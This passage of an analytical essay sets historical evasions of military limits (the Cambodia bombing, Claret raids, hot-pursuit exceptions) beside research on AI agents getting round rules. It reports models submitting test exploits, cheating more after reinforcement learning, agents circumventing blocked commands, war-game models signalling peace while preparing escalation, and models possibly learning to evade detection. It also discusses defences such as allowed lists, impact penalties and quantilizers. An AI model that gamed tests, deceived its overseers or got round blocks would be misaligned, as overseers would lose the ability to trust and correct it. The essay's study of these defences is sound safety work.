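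*SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports on 1,300 runs of very long programming tasks. Models tried some kind of exploit in 13.8 per cent of the runs and submitted one in 10.2 per cent. None of the 132 submitted exploits earned any reward. The defences caught every exploit that the auditors identified, but the auditors may have missed others. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26 per cent of its runs, compared with 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

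A low count of violations can also be misleading. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's misbehaviour, much of which was overt. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. The air force's routine records in 1969 likewise omitted the bombing of Cambodia.

Outside these experiments, AI laboratories reported several cases in 2026 in which their agents had exceeded their authorised scope.

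### A war game without a limit

A closer parallel to Indochina would be a war game in which a model has agreed to stay out of a neutral country and starts to lose. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. They could choose any of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. The rules as Payne describes them forbade none of these options, so the study did not test a limit of this kind.

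On each turn a model announced an intention publicly and chose its action privately, and the two did not have to match. Some models signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to escalate. This resembles Nixon's professed respect for Cambodian neutrality during the Menu bombing, but the game allowed bluffing, so the models broke no rule. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. That suggests there would be pressure to exceed a military limit in such a game, but it doesn't show whether a model would keep the limit, stretch it or secretly break it.

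### Misunderstanding, habit or search

A model that cheats despite an instruction may have misunderstood what its user wanted. It may be repeating a habit that training rewarded. Or it may be searching for whatever still scores well, which is the assumption behind the theory of the nearest unblocked strategy.

Misunderstanding is the easiest of these explanations to test, because a clearer instruction should fix it. The strictest wording in *ImpossibleBench* nearly eliminated GPT-5's use of forbidden shortcuts on short problems. This fits misunderstanding but does not prove it, since a firmer instruction might also change the behavior of a model that had already understood the rule. The ban on copying in the METR replication made no difference, which is hard to explain as misunderstanding.

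Gomez's records also suggest that models often noticed the problem. In 44 per cent of 1,800 runs, a model's visible reasoning or code comments expressed concern about the tests or other infrastructure, but only 12 per cent of final answers mentioned it. These figures cover both honest and cheating runs, so they do not show how often a model cheated knowingly. Some of the cheating surely came from confusion. Zhong and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.1 justified a wrong change as "backward compatibility", and they could not tell whether this was an excuse or a mistake.

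The best evidence that cheating is a trained habit comes from comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four such pairs and found that the models cheated 32 to 170 per cent more often after training. The average increase was 301 per cent in programming tasks and 43 per cent in other tasks. All the models had trained on maths and programming.

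A habit would produce that pattern, but training also made the models more capable, and some earlier versions could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of exploits rewarded in training from the effect of the general style of reasoning that training teaches. Rogero describes a more direct experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which human instructions conflicted with the grading algorithm. As training went on, o3 increasingly favoured the grader.

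More time to think should reduce impulsive cheating and increase deliberate cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested cheated more with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models in this test cheated at least as much with no reasoning, so models may cheat both on impulse and deliberately.

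There is less direct evidence that AI agents look for substitutes when a shortcut is forbidden. According to Rogero, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a software hosting site, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Rogero also argues that agents often escalate when one way of cheating is blocked, but the examples come from different models and tests, so they do not show a single agent going through the whole escalation.

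These results can rule out misunderstanding in particular cases, but they rarely distinguish habit from search. The two can also coexist, because training that rewards successful exploits may teach a model to look for new ones. A better experiment would block one shortcut, leave a less convenient one open, and count how often a model used the second before and after the block. Running it on the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that training had changed the response. To tell whether the second shortcut was new to the model, experimenters would also need its training records, which frontier developers do not usually release.

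## Writing limits that are harder to get round

Stricter wording sharply reduced cheating in some of the AI experiments and hardly changed it in others, so its effect depends heavily on the exact wording. Those who drafted the Indochina limits faced four choices that also arise when writing rules for an AI system.

### Four choices in drafting

A limit can forbid a means or an effect. Congress first banned a means, American ground combat troops, which left aircraft and hired soldiers free to fight. The 1973 cut-off came closer to banning an effect, because it stopped all combat by American forces in four countries, whatever they fought with. A rule against "drawing Cambodia deeper into the war" would have covered every substitute. But nobody could have said at the time whether a particular air strike broke it, and people still disagree about how much the bombing helped the Khmer Rouge. The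 best wording is probably broad enough to cover the obvious substitutes and based on something an outsider can observe, such as whether American aircraft dropped bombs.

Drafters can also choose between listing what they ban and listing what they allow. Cooper and Mansfield's draft of December 1969 did the second, limiting money for local forces in Laos to supplies, equipment, facilities and training. If officials think of something new, they can do it under a list of bans until Congress forbids it, but under a list of permissions they need Congress to approve it first. A list of permissions still needs narrow terms, since an official could describe a good deal of combat advice as "training". It also excludes harmless things that the drafters forgot.

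Someone has to decide when a limit's exceptions apply. General Lavelle decided for himself that North Vietnam's radars were always "activated against" his aircraft, so he no longer needed an attack to justify a raid. An official who wasn't responsible for carrying out raids would have had less reason to interpret the phrase that way. But moving the decision up the chain of command might not have helped, because several of Lavelle's superiors wanted the raids too.

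The last choice is whose records to rely on. Senators who asked about the bombing of Cambodia received figures compiled from the air force's own false reports. An independent record has to come from someone who does not take orders from the people bound by the limit. That person also needs access, which the Pathet Lao largely denied the Control Commission's inspectors in Laos.

### The Claret raids

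Britain also ran a secret cross-border campaign in these years, under rules that look much stricter than SOG's. President Sukarno of Indonesia opposed the new Federation of Malaysia, which Britain had agreed to defend. From 1963 he sent guerrillas, and later regular troops, into Sarawak and Sabah, the Malaysian states on Borneo. At first, five battalions had to guard a frontier more than 1,000 miles long, and the raiders could return to bases that the British were not allowed to attack.

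*CLARET Operations and Confrontation, 1964-1966* (Gregorian, 1991) shows that the British also began with hot pursuit. In April 1964 Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home told his Australian counterpart that troops could now follow raiders up to 3,000 yards (about 2.7 km) across the border. Planned attacks, code-named Claret, seem to have started after an Indonesian force landed on the coast of Malaya on 17 August.

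General Walter Walker, the director of operations in Borneo, wrote seven "Golden Rules" for them:

- He had to authorise every operation.
- Only trained and tested troops could take part.
- Raids had to stay within a limited depth and could only aim to thwart enemy offensives.
- Aircraft could not support a raid except in the most extreme emergency.
- The troops had to plan each raid on a sand table, a model of the ground, and rehearse for at least two weeks.
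- They had to swear secrecy, leave their identity discs behind and drop nothing in Indonesia, not even a cartridge case.
- No soldier could fall into enemy hands, alive or dead.

Walker took the first two rules seriously. He allowed only troops who had served a tour in Borneo to take part, which excluded most of the reinforcements. When Captain Jackman, a Gurkha company commander, asked to attack a camp at Long Medan, the brigade commander, then Walker, then the commander-in-chief came to see him. Each wanted more information, so each visit led to another reconnaissance across the border. The raid went ahead in January 1965 with 148 men. The approval procedure produced a well-prepared attack, but it also increased the number of border crossings.

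Gregorian concludes that commanders followed the rules faithfully, and he has good evidence that they followed those on preparation and secrecy. He found a record of only one helicopter evacuation from Indonesian territory. At least two soldiers were lost across the border, but there is no sign that the Indonesians found their bodies. Most crossings involved no fighting. According to Anzac Portal's *Claret operations*, an Australian government history, one Australian battalion carried out 32 operations in four months and had four major clashes.

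The depth limit grew much as SOG's did. It rose to 5,000 yards and then, by January 1965, to 10,000 yards (about nine kilometres). According to Anzac Portal's *The SAS in Borneo*, the Australian SAS, a special forces regiment, could eventually go up to 20,000 yards.

Commanders also stretched the rule about thwarting offensives. Walker had used the raids sparingly, to keep the Indonesians thinking about defence. General George Lea, who replaced him in March 1965, wanted more raids after Indonesian paratroopers attacked a British base. He had the Gurkhas dominate the first 5,000 yards beyond the border and then push the enemy back to 10,000. This thwarted offensives, but almost any successful attack on an army would do the same. In early 1966 a brigade commander struck at a force that was preparing to cross the border, and Gregorian remarks that he was "for once" able to use Claret as its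 planners had intended.

The approval requirement also loosened a little. Lea gave SAS patrols general permission to attack promising targets in the last two days of a reconnaissance. The ban on air support stayed in place, but it did not cover artillery. ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces, describes companies operating 5,000 yards or more inside Indonesia with support from field and even medium guns.

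Unlike those who directed SOG, the British repeatedly stopped their raids for political reasons. Lea suspended them after a failed coup in Jakarta on 30 September 1965, resumed them in November when the Indonesians attacked again, and soon suspended them a second time. On 25 March 1966, four companies were surrounding an Indonesian base when they were ordered to break off because Indonesia had secretly begun to explore peace. They were allowed only to shell the base before withdrawing. All cross-border activity ended on 28 May, well before the formal peace in August.

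Several features of this case may not recur. The British raided the country that was attacking them, whereas Cambodia was neutral. Secrecy was unusually easy because reporters could reach most of the frontier only by helicopter or small boat, and the army controlled both. The border villagers mostly helped the British. Indonesia's generals had their own reasons for keeping quiet about the raids, and Gregorian thinks Sukarno may never have known about them. Sukarno's government was collapsing for reasons that had little to do with Borneo, so it is hard to say how much Claret contributed to the peace.

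Britain and its allies kept the raids secret until 1974, and the official British records were still closed when Gregorian wrote, so he relied heavily on regimental histories and participants' recollections. Nobody outside the chain of command could check whether the troops obeyed the rules. They probably mostly did, because the commanders themselves feared a wider war. Claret is therefore good evidence that strict rules can work for people who share their purpose, but it does little to show that such rules would restrain someone looking for a way round them.

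### Rewriting the hot-pursuit exception

Suppose a government asks an AI campaign planner to reduce attacks from a neighbouring country and gives it the rule "no entry except in hot pursuit". The rule is meant to keep the war from spreading while letting soldiers finish a fight the enemy started.

The planner knows of an enemy camp five kilometres beyond the border, so it stations a battalion nearby and sends out a patrol. When the patrol sees three enemy scouts walking home, the battalion "pursues" them to the camp, destroys it and spends a month searching the surrounding hills. If a sighting counts as an engagement, this plan fits the wording of the rule, although it is really a cross-border raid that starts with a short chase.

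The government could add conditions. The distances and times below are invented.

| Condition | Gap it closes | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy fired first | Chasing people whom the unit only saw, or attacked itself | The unit gives up surprise and may take casualties before it can act |
| Contact has not broken since | Crossing hours or days later to attack whoever is there | An enemy who slips away for ten minutes in thick forest is safe |
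| No further than two kilometres | Using a skirmish at the border to reach a distant base | The enemy can put its camps at three kilometres |
| Back within six hours of the first shot | Staying to search or hold ground | Troops may have to leave weapons behind, and the enemy can predict when they will withdraw |
| An observer outside the command confirms the shot and the contact | Letting the unit certify its own exception | Confirmation takes time and needs surveillance, and the enemy may escape meanwhile |

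The conditions also close loopholes in one another. A planner might claim that a drone following the scouts for three days kept contact unbroken, but the six-hour limit would still rule out the pursuit.

If an observer had confirmed the State Department's account, the new rule would have allowed the crossing of early 1968, when American troops under fire went about 75 yards into Cambodia. It would have prohibited SOG's raids, the Menu bombing and the ground operation of 1970.

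A planner could still provoke a fight by sending a patrol past a known machine gun. SOG did something similar in 1970, when it sent men into Laos to lure enemy battalions into the open. A provoked fight could meet the first four conditions, so only the observer could stop it, and only if he had the authority to ask why the patrol was there. In a real fight there may be no time to ask. One compromise would let the commander cross on his own judgement but suspend the exception if the observer could not confirm the facts within a day. This would make a second abuse harder, though it would not prevent the first.

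### Limits that shelter the enemy

These conditions would also have ruled out Claret, since its raids took weeks to plan and rehearse. Anyone who thinks Claret was justified has a serious objection to the conditions.

Gregorian notes that whenever the British eased the pressure, the Indonesians went back on the offensive. During the lull of early 1966, boats again carried men and supplies along the Koemba river, which earlier raids had closed to them. In Cambodia, the American limits likewise protected the bases from which communist troops attacked South Vietnam. If only one side respects a border, the soldiers and villagers on that side suffer much of the harm. A broad ban can also block actions that nobody meant to forbid. Read literally, "no entry except in hot pursuit" would stop a helicopter from picking up a wounded pilot who had come down 100 metres over the line.

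Governments accept such limits knowing that they help the enemy, because they fear something worse. Washington left the Manchurian airfields alone in 1950 to keep the fighting inside Korea. If a limit becomes too damaging, a government can adopt a separate rule for planned raids, with its own approval procedure, without changing the meaning of "pursuit". Rescue flights could have their own exception.

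Setting such limits publicly is not always safe, however. Gregorian argues that publicity would have put Indonesia's prestige at stake and made it harder for Sukarno's successors to back down. If he is right, loose secret rules worked better in Borneo than strict public ones would have. But their success depended on commanders who wanted to keep the war small. A government would need good evidence that an AI planner had the same aim before giving it similar freedom.

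### Counterparts for AI systems

#### Allowed lists

An allowed list for an AI agent names the tools it may use and what it may do with them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard called Progent, which works outside the model and gives each tool call only the privileges it needs. An agent that sorts invoices might be allowed only to read one folder and write to one spreadsheet.

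An agent can misuse even a permitted tool. Models in *ImpossibleBench* that could not edit the tests could still cheat in the code the task required them to write.

#### Penalties for side effects

Designers can also penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out one version, called attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals. For each goal *i*, Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) measures how well the agent could still pursue that goal after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The agent compares this with a baseline action *a*₀, such as doing nothing, and maximises

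R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| ÷ scale

where R is the reward for the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty and the scale keeps the units comparable. Blowing up a bridge changes many things the agent could do next, so it may incur a large penalty even if no rule mentions bridges.

If λ is too small, the agent may still do harm, and if it is too large, the agent does almost nothing. Overman and Bayati tested a variant that uses scores from several overseers and adjusts λ after each observed failure. In text-based games, this variant substantially reduced ethical violations without lowering reward.

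*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the original method protects the agent's own options, not other people's. A military planner could destroy a village and lose very few of its own options. The choice of baseline also matters, because comparing the world with its starting state may penalise the agent for changes it did not cause (*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, 2025).

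#### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is an agent that chooses at random from the top-ranked share of possible actions, perhaps the top tenth, instead of taking the one with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, for example weighted by how likely a person would be to take them, and the agent ranks these actions by expected value.

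This limits the risk because choosing from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as high. Suppose a staff is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, and one of them is a disaster that scores best. The chance of picking it is 0.1 per cent with a random choice from all the plans, 1 per cent with a random choice from the top tenth, 10 per cent with one from the top hundredth, and 100 per cent with an optimizer.

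*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. A distribution based on what American commanders in Vietnam proposed in 1968 would have included many raids into Cambodia, so a quantilizer drawing on it would have proposed them too. Small risks also add up when an agent makes many such choices.

Recent work supports the general idea of choosing less sharply. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that generate several answers and keep the one an imperfect judge scores highest. As selection becomes sharper, true quality can rise at first and then fall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the related theoretical result that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a flawed goal causes catastrophe unless the goal contains an astronomical amount of information, but an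 agent with limited capabilities can still be useful.

The nearest practical test used simulated robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot consider up to 75 possible movements at a time, scored by a simulator with deliberate errors. They then replaced the top-scoring choice with a random one weighted towards high scores. A quantilizer differs slightly because it treats every option above its cut-off alike.

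| Error in the scorer | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, weighted choice | Violations, top score | Violations, weighted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These are modest gains, and each row uses the degree of randomness that worked well for that error. No single setting was best throughout.

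The same experiments are also relevant to the nearest unblocked strategy. Khattar and colleagues filtered out every movement the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then took the best of the rest. With five candidates, in 95 decisions the chosen movement was still an unsafe one that the filter had missed. With 75 candidates and the same filter, this happened in 161 decisions, because the wider search found more of the filter's mistakes.

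#### Stated purposes

Drafters can state the reason for a rule alongside it, as Anthropic tries to do in its constitution for its models. An agent that knows why a border matters might reject a bad plan that the drafters never imagined, and would not have to infer the reason from a series of fixes to the rule.

There is little direct evidence that giving reasons for a limit makes it harder to get round. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), models trained on written reasons as well as answers did better on unfamiliar language tasks, and the smaller models gained most. But those reasons explained correct answers, and learning them is different from obeying a prohibition that gets in the way of a goal.

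A stated purpose can also give an evader more room, as the exception for the "safe and orderly withdrawal" of American troops did.

#### Asking for a ruling

An agent that is unsure whether a plan is allowed could stop and ask. In Gomez's experiment, models cheated less when they had a tool for reporting faults, which suggests that a clear channel for raising problems helps.

Without special encouragement, though, models ask too few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which ten models consistently asked too few questions and another in which agents tended to invent missing details. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when the task left it unclear. Higher stakes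 may not be enough to change this. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering when the penalty for a mistake was high enough that they should have abstained.

If agents asked more questions, people might not keep up. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies how to ration one person's attention. In its case study, each agent must choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, but nobody has told it the deadline. It can search the documents, do work that does not depend on the deadline, or ask.

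Questions about whether something is permitted are harder to ration, because the agent may have a goal that favours not asking. A supervisor who gets too many requests may also stop examining them. SOG's commanders came to treat silence from headquarters as permission, so a system that asks for rulings should treat silence as a refusal.
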